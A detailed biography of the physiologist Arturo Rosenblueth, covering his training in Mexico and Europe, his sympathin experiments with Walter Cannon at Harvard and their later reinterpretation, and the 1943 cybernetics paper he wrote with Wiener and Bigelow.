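# Arturo Rosenblueth: A Professional Biography, from Walter Cannon's Harvard Laboratory to CINVESTAV

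## Medical training in Mexico, Berlin and Paris, and the physiology of his time

Arturo Rosenblueth Stearns (1900–1970) was a Mexican physiologist who studied how nerves control the heart, blood vessels and other organs. He spent fourteen years at Harvard Medical School, mostly working with Walter B. Cannon, a leading American physiologist. He and two colleagues, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, wrote one of the founding papers of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He returned to Mexico in 1944 and set up the physiology laboratory of the National Institute of Cardiology. He later became the first director of CINVESTAV, the research center of the National Polytechnic Institute.

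Rosenblueth's career is worth following both for the science and because he came from a country that had very little science when he started. Efrén del Pozo, a former pupil from the Harvard years, wrote in *El fisiólogo Arturo Rosenblueth* (1971) that the Mexico of Rosenblueth's youth gave him no chance to develop as a scientist, that he became a physiologist abroad, and that luck had a good deal to do with his return.

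### From Monterrey to Paris

Short biographies of Rosenblueth disagree about his education. The safest dates are in the earliest account, the Guggenheim Foundation's *Arturo Rosenblueth Stearns*, an entry from its report for 1929–30. It lists preparatory school in Monterrey from 1913 to 1917, the National School of Medicine in Mexico City from 1918 to 1921, the University of Berlin in 1923, and a medical degree from the University of Paris in 1927.

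Rosenblueth's early education in music and languages mattered later. His father, a clothes merchant of Hungarian Jewish origin, made all the children learn musical instruments. Marist priests at a school in Mexico City taught him from French and German books until the Revolution forced him to return to his parents in Monterrey. He could therefore read French when he came across three books on the philosophy of science by the mathematician Henri Poincaré at the preparatory school. In *Entre la experimentación y los modelos abstractos*, his biographer Ruth Guzik Glantz traces to this reading his lifelong interest in how we come to know the material world. Rosenblueth recalled his reading of Poincaré more than fifty years later, in his last book.

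Rosenblueth entered the National School of Medicine at seventeen. His classmate Raoul Fournier described the school in *Arturo Rosenblueth* (1971), a memorial issue of the Revista de la Universidad de México. The physiology lecture ran from three to four in the afternoon, right after the main meal of the day, and most of the class dozed through it. The laboratory was a cramped room at the end of a passage. For their first practical exercise, Fournier and Rosenblueth had to blacken a recording drum with soot so that it could record movements, as physiologists did at the time, and they covered themselves in soot too. The professor, Fernando Ocaranza, laughed and gave them the top mark.

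Rosenblueth broke off his medical studies in Mexico before earning a degree because the money ran out. Guzik Glantz puts the break about two years after he entered, slightly earlier than the foundation's dates imply. He supported himself by playing the piano in two cafés, La Europea and Lady Baltimore, and in cinemas showing silent films. Camp, in *Rosenblueth, Arturo Stearns (1900–1970)*, mistakenly has him graduating in Mexico in 1921, as do other short biographies, probably because the foundation lists that as the year his Mexican studies ended. Fournier's memoir is further evidence that he had no Mexican degree. Fournier, who already had one, went straight to a hospital post when he arrived in Paris, whereas Rosenblueth had to begin with physiology, chemistry and physics for medical students.

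The sources disagree about who got Rosenblueth to Europe. In one article, Guzik Glantz credits Rosendo Amor, whom she names as director of the medical school, with obtaining a scholarship for Berlin after Rosenblueth had failed to find a hospital job or a university grant. Her later account, *Analogías entre hombre y máquina* (Guzik Glantz, 2014), names Guillermo Parra as the director who backed him and says that Felipe Bockenheimer, a professor of surgery in Berlin, arranged the money. Fournier remembered that Arturo's elder brother, Emilio, sent him abroad. Rosenblueth may have had both a scholarship and his brother's help, but Guzik Glantz's two accounts cannot both be right about the director, and the sources do not settle which is correct.

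Rosenblueth spent six months in Berlin. He later called the stay disagreeable because of the hostility he met there toward Jews and Latin Americans. He then moved to Paris, where he lived from 1924, according to the curriculum vitae in the memorial issue. Fournier found him there in a hotel room opposite the Sorbonne, with a grand piano and copies of Descartes's *Discourse on Method* and Claude Bernard's *Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine*. Bernard, a French physiologist, had argued in his 1865 book that medicine should rest primarily on experiments into the chemistry and physics of the body, and only secondarily on the patient's symptoms.

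At first Rosenblueth had no settled direction, and by Fournier's account he liked delivering babies as much as physiology. He took a course on Bernard's work from Charles Richet. He learned neurology at the Pitié hospital from Joseph Babinski, whose test of the reflex in the sole of the foot helps doctors distinguish paralysis caused by nerve damage from hysterical paralysis. In the autumn of 1925 he became an honorary assistant to Eugène Gley, the professor of physiology, and in 1927 he took his degree under the neurologist J. A. Sicard. The one French publication in the foundation's list, also from 1927, reports two clinical cases of spasm on one side of the face. He went home intending to be a clinician.

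### Posts in Mexico, 1927–1930

He opened a consulting room for nervous and mental patients in his family's home and worked briefly at La Castañeda, the Mexico City asylum. He gave up practice because he disliked the rule-of-thumb treatments used there. Fournier then spoke to José Zozaya, director of the Institute of Hygiene, who was gathering a few young men to do research. Zozaya let each man choose his own field if he first wrote down a hypothesis and a program of work. Rosenblueth and Teófilo Ortiz chose physiology, specifically the mechanism of breathing.

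This was the closest thing to a research post that Mexico could offer him, but it did not last. Under a new head of public health, officials dismissed everyone who did not make serums and vaccines, including Zozaya. Del Pozo called Rosenblueth's dismissal arbitrary and thought the memory of it still made him afraid to return in 1944. Fournier has him going more or less directly from the institute to Boston. However, the Guggenheim Foundation lists him as head of the institute's research section only in 1927–28, and as professor of biology and physiology at the School of Medicine from 1928, so he spent about two years in between, mainly teaching.

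He had begun as Ocaranza's assistant, which was an honor. When the school split a physiology class of 600 students in two, he taught one half, along with other courses. He also worked for the juvenile court. He still did some research and published in two Mexican journals, but nobody paid him to do research full time.

Hardly anyone else in Mexico had such a post either. *José Joaquín Izquierdo y la fisiología mexicana* (Castañeda López, 2007) describes physiology as a subject that students learned almost entirely from books. The School of Medicine acquired its first physiology laboratory in 1900 and a second, on the roof, in 1910. A program of exercises was ready for the second laboratory, but the Revolution broke out and the practical course never took place. Years later the lecturers still had no room of their own. Classes occasionally saw someone measure blood pressure or count blood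 cells.

Two men were trying to change this, and both had taught Rosenblueth. Ocaranza, who took over the physiology chair in the middle of the Revolution, founded a second chair in 1924 for the physiology of disease, so that clinical teachers would learn to think about function. His former assistant, José Joaquín Izquierdo, wanted students to do real experiments in Bernard's manner, and wanted teachers who only taught and did research, paid enough that they didn't need a second job. Castañeda López notes that Izquierdo did rather little experimental work himself. In 1927 Izquierdo won a Rockefeller fellowship and went to Cannon's laboratory, three years before Rosenblueth. He wrote home that in Boston even the course for dentists included simple exercises that no one had yet done in Mexico. He paid 30 dollars for the apparatus that Cannon had just replaced, plus 163 for repairs, and had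 it sent to the military medical school in Mexico City. When he came back in 1931, he found it in a chest of drawers, unused and covered in dust. Part of the school had collapsed in 1930, killing two students, and his teaching laboratory no longer existed.

Bernard's program had able advocates in Mexico before 1930 but very few people in a position to carry it out, so a Mexican who wanted to do experiments for a living had to go abroad.

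### How a nerve acts on an organ

At Harvard, Rosenblueth took up the study of the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that regulate the heart, blood vessels, gut and glands without conscious control. Its sympathetic nerves prepare the body for exertion or danger. They speed up the heart, narrow many blood vessels and widen the pupils, but they also slow the movements of the gut, so they excite some organs and inhibit others. The vagus nerve, part of the other main division, the parasympathetic, slows the heart.

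Cannon saw the sympathetic nerves as the main means of what he named homeostasis, the body's active maintenance of steady internal conditions. The idea goes back to Bernard, who had noticed that the fluid around the cells stays much the same when conditions outside the body change. Cannon asked what keeps it stable. In the cold, for example, sympathetic nerves narrow the skin's blood vessels, so less heat escapes. Monnier relates in *Rosenblueth, Arturo* that Cannon and Rosenblueth later removed the chains of sympathetic nerve cells on both sides of a cat's spine, and the animal survived.

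This leaves open how the nerve passes its signal to the organ. By 1900 physiologists had recorded the electrical impulse that runs along a nerve. They had also come to accept, from Santiago Ramón y Cajal's microscope work, that nerve cells are separate units that touch without merging, and Charles Sherrington had named the point of contact the synapse. Most of those who worked with electrical instruments assumed that the current in one cell sets off a current in the next. Bechtel (2023), in *Minding the gap*, calls this the default position, which few people argued for because few saw a need to. Those who did argue for it pointed to speed. A signal crosses from nerve to nerve in one or two thousandths of a second, which seemed too little time for a chemical to leave one cell and act on another.

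The rival idea, that nerves act by releasing chemicals, came from people who studied drugs. They knew that some substances imitate the effects of nerves remarkably well. Muscarine, a mushroom poison, slows the heart just as the vagus nerve does. This resemblance was weak evidence that the nerve itself releases a chemical, and for a long time hardly anyone drew that conclusion.

The first to come close was Thomas Elliott, a student at Cambridge, in 1904. The physiologist John Langley, under whom he worked, had found that an extract of the adrenal gland has much the same effect on the body as stimulating the sympathetic nerves. Elliott made the comparison organ by organ, using adrenaline, the gland's main hormone. He then cut sympathetic nerves, waited for them to degenerate, and found that adrenaline still worked, so it had to be acting on the muscle itself rather than through the nerve endings.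 If adrenaline has the same effect on the muscle as the nerve does, perhaps the nerve acts by releasing adrenaline. Elliott suggested this in the last sentence of a short abstract, in wording that Tansey (2022), in *The synapse*, finds ambiguous. His long paper of the following year treats it as only one possibility, and he soon left research for clinical medicine.

Langley took up the suggestion and proposed that the muscle cell contains "receptive substances" with which adrenaline combines. Some lead to excitation and others to inhibition, and the result depends on the proportion of each. We now call such substances receptors. Langley's proposal could explain why sympathetic nerves excite one organ and quiet another, since a single chemical could do both. Henry Dale, a pharmacologist in London, then tested a long series of compounds related to adrenaline and found that one of them, noradrenaline,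 matched the effect of the sympathetic nerves more closely than adrenaline itself. Dale did not pursue this because nobody had found noradrenaline in an animal.

No experiment had yet detected the substance as it passed from nerve to organ. Walter Dixon tried to do this in 1907. He stimulated the vagus for half an hour, made an extract of the heart and applied it to a second heart. The extract inhibited the second heart, but his result met with such disbelief that he dropped the subject.

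Otto Loewi, an Austrian pharmacologist, succeeded in 1921 with a similar but simpler arrangement:

1. He took two frog hearts and kept them beating in salt solution. The first still had its vagus nerve; the second had none.
2. He stimulated the vagus of the first heart, which slowed, as everyone would have expected.
3. He transferred some of the fluid from the first heart to the second.
4. The second heart slowed too, although no nerve had acted on it.

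Only fluid had passed between the hearts, so it must have carried a substance released when the nerve was active. Loewi called it *Vagusstoff*, "vagus substance." He then stimulated the sympathetic nerves of the first heart, which beat faster, and the fluid made the second heart beat faster too, an effect that no electrical theory could explain.

Loewi liked to say that the experiment came to him in a dream and that he had his proof by five in the morning. According to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, the work took some weeks, and winter helped. The slowing fibers in a frog's vagus dominate in that season, and in a cold room the enzyme that destroys the substance works slowly, so enough survives to reach the second heart. Others often failed to repeat the result, and Loewi sometimes failed too. A demonstration at the 1926 international physiology congress in Stockholm convinced many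 doubters, at least about the heart. It was still unknown whether other nerves worked the same way and what the two substances were chemically.

Guzik Glantz gives Rosenblueth and Cannon too much credit in writing that they discovered the chemical nature of nervous transmission at a time when scientists believed it to be purely electrical. Elliott had suggested chemical transmission when Rosenblueth was three years old, and Loewi had done his experiment while Rosenblueth was between medical schools. Much still remained to be discovered in 1930: whether the sympathetic nerves of mammals release a substance, what that substance is, and how it can have opposite effects on different organs.

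### The Guggenheim fellowship

Rosenblueth got the chance to work on these questions through the Guggenheim Foundation in New York, which extended its fellowships to Latin America in 1930, beginning with Mexico. There were fifty candidates from various parts of the country, according to Guzik Glantz, and the foundation chose two. The mathematician Alfonso Nápoles Gándara went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Rosenblueth planned to study physiology and biochemistry at Harvard under Cannon, whose laboratory was already investigating a substance that sympathetic nerves release into the blood. His fellowship ran for twelve months from September 10, 1930. The School of Medicine in Mexico City gave him a year's paid leave, evidently expecting him to return.

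## The sympathin experiments with Walter Cannon at Harvard

Rosenblueth arrived in Boston in September 1930, a few months before Cannon announced the name "sympathin" for the substance in the blood. In 1921, the year of Loewi's frog heart experiments, Cannon and J. E. Uridil had stimulated the nerves of a cat's liver and seen the heart speed up, even though they had cut the nerves to the heart, so something must have reached it through the blood. The Swedish physiologist Ulf von Euler (1970), in his Nobel lecture, *Adrenergic neurotransmitter functions*, ranks this experiment with Loewi's as the first proof of chemical transmission. That seems generous, because Cannon took his substance for a product of the liver, whereas Loewi had set out to test whether nerves release chemicals and concluded that they do.

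### The denervated organ as a detector

Cannon cut the nerves to the heart and used it to detect substances in the blood. An organ whose nerves have been cut receives no signals from the brain or spinal cord, so if it responds when someone stimulates a nerve elsewhere in the body, the cause must have come through the blood. Over the days after the nerves are cut, the organ also becomes more sensitive to substances in the blood and can respond to traces too small to affect a normal organ.

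The adrenal glands are the main source of error. They release adrenaline into the blood when sympathetic nerves are active, and adrenaline strongly speeds up a denervated heart. The experimenter therefore also has to remove the glands or cut their nerves. Even then, the method shows only that some substance has arrived and what it does, not what the substance is.

Cannon described such an experiment to the Yale Medical Society in January 1931, according to The Harvard Crimson's *In the Graduate Schools*. He cut all the nerves to a cat's heart and to every organ known to produce hormones, and cut across the upper spinal cord. He left only a few strands running from the cord to the smooth muscle of the lower abdomen (smooth muscle is the involuntary kind found in the gut and blood vessels). The heart rate did not change when the front half of the animal struggled, but it slowly rose when the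 hind half did. Blocking the blood flow to and from the lower abdomen held back this acceleration, which resumed when Cannon restored the flow.

Cannon and Zénon Bacq, a visiting Belgian physiologist, published the work that year. They suggested the name "sympathin" for a substance that enters the blood after nerve stimulation and acts as sympathetic impulses do, according to Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*. In their title they called it a hormone produced by sympathetic action on smooth muscle, because they mistakenly thought the muscle released it rather than the nerve. This mistake shaped the theory that Rosenblueth and Cannon built two years later.

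Rosenblueth first worked on improving the detectors. His paper with the Argentine Teodoro Schlossberg, listed in the Huntington's library record of the laboratory's papers, *Studies on conditions of activity in endocrine organs*, dealt with using cocaine to sensitize blood vessels to sympathin and measuring sympathin "in terms of adrenalin." Cocaine strengthens the response, so small amounts of sympathin can be detected, and the experimenter can then look for the dose of adrenaline that produces an equal effect. With Philip Bard, Rosenblueth studied the nerves of the nictitating membrane, the cat's third eyelid, which contracts when its sympathetic nerves are active and is therefore a convenient detector.

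Measuring sympathin in units of adrenaline makes sense only if the two substances act alike. If the same quantity of sympathin matches one dose of adrenaline on the eyelid and a quite different dose on another organ, it has no single value in those units. Rosenblueth and Cannon soon found that sympathin and adrenaline did not act alike.

### Sympathin E and sympathin I

Their 1933 paper, *Sympathin E and Sympathin I*, begins with evidence that sympathin is not adrenaline. They gave cats ergotoxine, a drug from the ergot fungus that blocks most of adrenaline's excitatory effects but leaves the inhibitory ones. Adrenaline normally raises blood pressure because it narrows more vessels than it widens. After ergotoxine, only the widening remains, and the pressure falls. Stimulating the liver nerves in the treated cats still raised the pressure. If those nerves had simply sent adrenaline into the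 blood, the pressure should have fallen.

The second part of the paper compares two detectors, the nictitating membrane and the uterus of a non-pregnant cat. Adrenaline makes the membrane contract and the uterus relax. Rosenblueth and Cannon asked whether sympathin from different parts of the body would have both effects. The splanchnic nerves, which supply the gut and other abdominal organs, gave a different result from the nerves of the liver alone.

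| Source of the substance in the blood | Nictitating membrane | Non-pregnant uterus |
|---|---|---|
| Injected adrenaline | Contracts | Relaxes |
| Splanchnic nerves, without the adrenal glands | Contracts | Relaxes |
| Liver nerves | Contracts | Does not relax |

They inferred that there were two sympathins, sympathin E, which excites, and sympathin I, which inhibits. The liver nerves produce more or less only sympathin E. The splanchnic nerves produce both, which is plausible because these nerves excite some abdominal organs and inhibit others.

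To explain where two substances could come from, they supposed that the responding cell contains a substance "H." Del Pozo credits this idea to Rosenblueth. The theory runs as follows:

1. Sympathetic nerve endings everywhere release the same mediator, which is adrenaline or something close to it.
2. In the responding cell the mediator combines with H. Some cells have an excitatory form of H and others an inhibitory form.
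3. The compound, which is sympathin E or sympathin I, makes the cell contract or relax.
4. Some of the compound leaks into the blood and has the same kind of effect, excitatory or inhibitory, on distant organs.

The theory accounts for all three rows of the table. Injected adrenaline has not yet combined with anything, so it can combine with whichever H it meets and can both excite and inhibit. Sympathin from the liver has already become sympathin E, so it can contract the eyelid but can't relax the uterus.

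However, the results in the table could also be explained by one sympathin released in different amounts, which is the simplest alternative to two. The splanchnic nerves supply a much larger area than the liver nerves, so they may have released more of it. If the uterus is less sensitive to it than the eyelid is, a small quantity will affect only the eyelid. To rule this out, one would have to compare stimulations that contract the eyelid equally and see whether the uterus still responds differently.

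A mixture of two substances, neither purely excitatory nor purely inhibitory, would also explain the results. Sympathetic nerves might release one that contracts the eyelid strongly and relaxes the uterus weakly, while tissue outside the adrenal glands in the splanchnic region adds a little adrenaline. No row shows the uterus relaxing while the eyelid stays still, which sympathin I alone should produce. The evidence that sympathin differs from adrenaline was therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has separate excitatory and inhibitory forms.

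Cannon and Rosenblueth kept the theory and included it in their book *Autonomic Neuro-Effector Systems* (1937), which gathered the laboratory's experiments and arguments on chemical transmission. Del Pozo wrote in 1971 that nobody had surpassed it as a synthesis of the subject. It may well have still been the best single account of the older experiments, but by then its explanation of excitation and inhibition had been out of date for more than twenty years.

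### Noradrenaline and the two receptors

In 1946, von Euler identified the sympathetic transmitter of mammals as noradrenaline, which Dale had set aside decades earlier. He made extracts of sympathetic nerves, such as those to the spleen, and of the organs they supply, and found that the active substance differed from adrenaline. He could tell the two apart by testing an extract on, for example, a cat's blood pressure and part of a hen's gut, which differ in their relative sensitivity to the two compounds. He used the same reasoning as the 1933 paper, but had pure samples of both candidates to compare.

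Later work in von Euler's laboratory showed that the noradrenaline comes from the nerves. After the nerves to the heart were cut and degenerated, the heart's noradrenaline fell to very low levels or disappeared, and it returned to roughly normal when the nerves grew back. The heart muscle was present throughout, so Cannon and Bacq had been wrong to think that muscle was the source. Von Euler also pointed out that Loewi had been right about the frog, which is an exception because its sympathetic nerves do release adrenaline.

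If the same transmitter excites some organs and inhibits others, the difference must lie mainly in the organs, as the American pharmacologist Raymond Ahlquist argued in 1948. He compared the strength of several compounds related to adrenaline on a range of organs, and found one order of strength on some organs and a different order on others. He concluded that there were two kinds of receptor, which he named alpha and beta. He presented this as directly opposed to the theory of two sympathins, though he still thought that the one mediator was adrenaline.

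Ahlquist's idea met resistance too. Maehle (2009), in *A binding question*, a history of the receptor concept, reports that the *Journal of Pharmacology and Experimental Therapeutics* rejected the paper and that Ahlquist published it in another journal through personal contacts with its editor. Five years earlier, Dale had doubted whether the term "adrenaline-receptors" did more than restate the fact that some cells respond to adrenaline. Most pharmacologists accepted Ahlquist's idea only after 1965, when James Black introduced propranolol, a drug that blocks beta receptors.

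Noradrenaline and the two receptors explain the results of 1933 fairly well. *Roles of Beta2- and Beta3-Adrenoceptor Polymorphisms in Hypertension and Metabolic Syndrome*, a modern review, notes that alpha receptors bind both adrenaline and noradrenaline, but noradrenaline more strongly. The eyelid contracts through alpha receptors, so it responded to everything in the table. The uterus of a non-pregnant cat relaxes through beta receptors of a type that adrenaline activates strongly and noradrenaline only weakly. Noradrenaline from the liver nerves would therefore contract the eyelid but have little effect on the uterus.

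The ergotoxine experiment depends on the same difference. Ergotoxine blocks alpha receptors, which narrow the blood vessels, so adrenaline widens the vessels through beta receptors and the pressure falls. *Tribute to Alberto J. Kaumann*, a memorial article on a pharmacologist of these receptors, distinguishes the beta receptors that stimulate the heart from those that relax blood vessels. Noradrenaline raises the pressure because it still stimulates the heart but has little effect on the beta receptors in the vessels, and it can also act on any alpha receptors left unblocked.

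The splanchnic result is harder to explain. The larger area may have released enough noradrenaline to relax the uterus, or the mixture may have contained some adrenaline. Von Euler found a little adrenaline in almost every organ and assumed that it came from chromaffin cells, the cells that make it in the adrenal gland. Either explanation would account for the result without a sympathin I.

Cannon and Rosenblueth proposed that sympathin E and sympathin I were compounds formed inside the responding cell, where the first excited and the second inhibited. Adrenaline and noradrenaline each do both, depending on the receptor, so the common claim that the two men had discovered these hormones under other names is wrong. The same bibliography's entry on Rosenblueth makes this claim, describing the excitatory and inhibitory sympathins as "now known as epinephrine and norepinephrine" (the American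 names for adrenaline and noradrenaline). Even if the sympathins are matched to the hormones, the entry has the order backwards, because sympathin E, the substance that the liver nerves released, was most likely noradrenaline.

Sympathins E and I do not correspond exactly to alpha and beta receptors. Alpha receptors mostly excite smooth muscle and beta receptors mostly inhibit it, but beta receptors excite the heart, and alpha receptors help to reduce activity in the gut.

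Del Pozo made a more careful defense of his teacher. He granted that von Euler and Ahlquist had corrected the theory, but argued that H, which differed from cell to cell according to the receptors, could be taken as a basis for Ahlquist's discovery. He was partly right, since Rosenblueth correctly held that the responding cell determines whether the effect is excitation or inhibition. But a receptor stays in place when the transmitter binds to it, while H was supposed to leave the cell as part of a new substance and act elsewhere, and that part of the theory failed. Langley had proposed excitatory and inhibitory receptive substances almost thirty years before, without this extra step, so H seems to me more a departure from his idea than a step toward Ahlquist's.

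### The dispute with Eccles

While the identity of sympathin was in doubt, Cannon and Rosenblueth were also defending chemical transmission itself. Their best-known opponent, the Australian physiologist John Eccles, held that transmission at many junctions was electrical. Guzik Glantz says that the argument, nicknamed "the war of the soups and the sparks," lasted almost two decades. According to del Pozo, the supporters of chemical transmission, including Loewi, Dale and Bacq, called themselves "chemogonists" and their opponents "electragonists."

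The sympathin experiments were relevant to only part of this argument. They concerned organs such as blood vessels and the uterus, which respond slowly, and the electrical theory was weakest for these organs. Eccles based his case on the fast junctions between nerve cells and between nerve and skeletal muscle. A substance that takes many seconds to reach the heart through the blood provides little evidence about how those junctions work. Dale and his colleagues in London did more to answer Eccles by showing that fast junctions release acetylcholine, the same substance as Loewi's *Vagusstoff*.

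Rosenblueth reviewed the whole field in *The Transmission of Nerve Impulses at Neuroeffector Junctions and Peripheral Synapses* (1950), which he dedicated to Cannon's memory. In 1951 Eccles and two colleagues recorded from inside nerve cells in the spinal cord and found that inhibition changed the voltage in the opposite direction from what Eccles's electrical theory predicted. The result settled the argument about the spinal cord in favor of chemical transmission, the side Rosenblueth had taken. Eccles gave up his theory and became a leading researcher on chemical transmission.

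### The Nobel Prize

Dale and Loewi shared the 1936 Nobel Prize for Physiology or Medicine for their work on chemical transmission. Time's *Medicine Nobel Prizes* (1936) overstated the finding when it reported that Loewi had discovered, and Dale proved, that nervous impulses are chemical and not electrical. The impulse along the nerve is electrical, and only its passage to the next cell is chemical. Cannon never won the prize. Guzik Glantz counts eight nominations and attributes three of them, in 1935, 1936 and 1937, to Cannon's work with Rosenblueth. The official archive, Nobel Prize's *Walter B Cannon*, lists 27 nominations between 1921 and 1945, six of them in those three years.

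The nominators' reasons only partly support her. In his 1935 nomination, Bengt Hamilton of Chicago cited digestion, shock and the function of endocrine organs. The last of these could include the sympathin papers, which appeared in a series on endocrine organs, but he did not name them. In 1936 Homer Smith mentioned "sympathin A and B," evidently meaning E and I, while George Minot left sympathin out. Bernardo Houssay included it in 1937, along with homeostasis and X-ray studies of digestion. Boris Babkin had already singled out sympathin, as the "local hormone" released by smooth muscle, in his 1932 nomination, before the two-sympathin theory existed.

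Cannon had tied his name to the disputed sympathin theory just before the 1936 Nobel Prize was awarded. Only the committee's own assessments, which the nominations don't include, could settle whether this kept him from sharing the prize. Smith counted the theory in his favor, and neither of Rosenblueth's biographers blames it for the outcome. Guzik Glantz cites historians who thought that the joint work had brought Cannon close to the prize, and del Pozo put the outcome down to chance. A simpler explanation is that Loewi had the clearer experiment in 1921, and he and Dale could name acetylcholine as a transmitter, whereas Cannon still did not know what sympathin was. Loewi evidently thought that Cannon deserved a prize, because he nominated him in 1942, for work on emotion and the sympathetic and adrenal system, and again in 1945.

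The Nobel archive lists only one nomination for Rosenblueth. G. Guzmán of Mexico nominated him, apparently in 1952, for his contributions to cybernetics, not for his work on sympathin.

### Rosenblueth's place in the laboratory

Rosenblueth had come for a year and stayed for almost fourteen. He published four papers in his first year, and the Guggenheim Foundation renewed his fellowship. It refused a third year because fellows were supposed to take what they had learned back to their own countries. Cannon then found him a salary in the tutoring budget. Guzik Glantz says he became an assistant professor then, in about 1932, but a University of Sonora profile dates his academic post from 1934. He was probably a tutor and instructor until 1934 and then became an assistant professor.

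Rosenblueth had unusual responsibility for his rank. Del Pozo, who joined the laboratory in 1940, thought Rosenblueth did more of the department's work than anyone except Cannon, although several physiologists there were older and more senior, including Alexander Forbes and Hallowell Davis. Rosenblueth directed the research of a group of younger physiologists, took an active part in a weekly seminar on work in progress, and taught two courses for physiologists, one on mathematics and one on electricity. When Harvard asked its first-year medical students which teacher had inspired them most, they voted unanimously for him.

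Rosenblueth also did experiments requiring delicate surgery, which Cannon could no longer perform because of a skin disease that Guzik Glantz traces to Cannon's early work with X-rays. Rosenblueth was a pianist and had the dexterity for it. He also drew up the laboratory's requests for funds and equipment, and sometimes designed new apparatus with Albert Grass, an engineer who founded a well-known instrument company.

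By 1944 Rosenblueth had written 91 papers, 14 of them alone and only 13 with Cannon. He wrote the other 64 with students and visitors, including physiologists from Argentina, Chile, China and several European countries. Most of his output came from a research group he largely ran himself, which studied smooth muscle, nerve cells outside the brain, the heart and the cerebral cortex, though most accounts of these years focus on the sympathin theory. Cannon praised him constantly, but in del Pozo's view Harvard never gave him the recognition he had earned.

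## Leaving Harvard for the National Institute of Cardiology, and the work with Norbert Wiener

At Harvard Rosenblueth also ran a monthly seminar on scientific method, through which he met Norbert Wiener, the mathematician with whom he wrote his best-known paper. The members, mostly young scientists from the medical school, had dinner at a round table in Vanderbilt Hall. Then someone read a paper and the others criticized it. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) remembered the criticism as good-natured but unsparing, and people who could not stand it did not come back. According to Guzik Glantz, the early members included Robert Morison, George Acheson and Fiorindo Simeone from the laboratory, and the instrument maker Albert Grass.

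Manuel Sandoval Vallarta, a Mexican physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), brought Wiener to the group in about 1933. Wiener had taught Vallarta and had attended a Harvard seminar on the group's subject twenty years before. The group also needed someone who could check the mathematics.

Rosenblueth and Wiener agreed that the best opportunities in science lay between the established fields. In their view, a mathematician working with physiologists did not need to know how to do an experiment, but had to understand one well enough to criticize it and suggest another. The physiologist had to understand what a theorem implied about physiology. They talked for years about founding an institute based on these ideas, but had no joint project until the war.

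Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were then working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. The gunner has to fire at where the plane will be when the shell arrives, so the calculation involves the habits of both the gunner and the pilot. Wiener and Bigelow came to think that people control their movements by feedback, much as a ship's steering engine controls the rudder. The engine compares the rudder's position with the position the wheel calls for and uses the difference to correct it. If it corrects too hard, the rudder overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, and swings wildly. They asked Rosenblueth whether any patients moved like this. He answered at once that patients with purpose tremor did, and that the condition was often associated with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement.

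Guzik Glantz instead writes that they consulted Rosenblueth about the decisions a pilot might make and, in her 2014 article, that they chose him because he and Cannon were already interested in feedback. In Wiener's account, which is firsthand and more specific, the engineering idea came first and Rosenblueth supplied the medical evidence. Still, homeostasis also depends on correcting departures from a steady state, so the idea can hardly have been strange to Rosenblueth after ten years with Cannon.

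Rosenblueth presented the idea in New York in 1942, at a Josiah Macy Foundation meeting on inhibition in the nervous system, which he attended in Cannon's place. Interest in his talk led to the Macy conferences on cybernetics, held from 1946 to 1953. He was one of their 24 core members, but by then he was living in Mexico.

### "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology"

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified the behavior of animals and machines without regard to what is inside them. They defined behavior as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. Their classification has four steps, and each step after the first divides only the behavior that had the property tested in the previous step.

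| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object itself supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive: a thrown object |
| Can an observer interpret the behavior as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behavior while it is under way? | Feedback, or "teleological": carrying a glass to the mouth | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
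| Does the object aim at the goal's future position? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

Prediction has further degrees. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, whereas someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The three men thought human beings might differ from other mammals partly in the degree of prediction they can reach.

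"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its own behavior is not purposeful because it does not move toward a final condition. The paper takes the idea of purpose from voluntary action. A person who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to the mouth, not which muscles to contract.

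Feedback is negative when the remaining error controls the movement. For example, a hand reaching for a glass slows as the gap closes and comes back if it goes too far. With poor damping, each correction overshoots by more than the last. A patient with a damaged cerebellum spills water this way, with swings that grow as the glass nears the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

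"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior that is controlled by the error, meaning the remaining difference from the goal. A snake striking at a frog also has a purpose, but its strike is too fast for feedback from the frog to change it. The usual summary of the paper, that purpose is negative feedback, is therefore slightly inaccurate. However, the paper also states that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the snake example unless the snake's look at the frog before striking counts as feedback.

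In this restricted sense, a teleological system can be fully deterministic, because the error that steers the hand is present as the hand moves. Scientists had distrusted teleology because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one, which this sense of the word does not require.

Their broadest claim was that one scheme covers the outward behavior of both animals and machines. They said that the two differ a great deal inside. For example, a human eye, with about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods, takes in a picture all at once, while a television receiver of the time scanned it point by point. They left open whether scientists should always study animals and machines by the same methods, noting only that no difference in kind had appeared so far.

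The paper contains no experiments, no equations, no claim that machines think or feel, and no warning about machines. Wiener wrote his warnings in 1947, in the first person singular and without Rosenblueth's signature. He warned that automatic machinery would devalue routine mental work, as the steam shovel had devalued digging, and would help to concentrate power.

The anthropologist Margaret Mead called the article "the first great paper on cybernetics" in an interview quoted in Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that if behavior is purposeful whenever someone may interpret it as directed to a goal, an ingenious observer can find purpose in almost anything. The definition also overlooks the fact that people know their own purposes without having to watch what they do. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and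 Wiener (1950) maintained that purpose is a useful concept for describing behavior and that science should study people by the methods it applies to machines. Taylor replied that the philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed virtually the same thesis in 1917.

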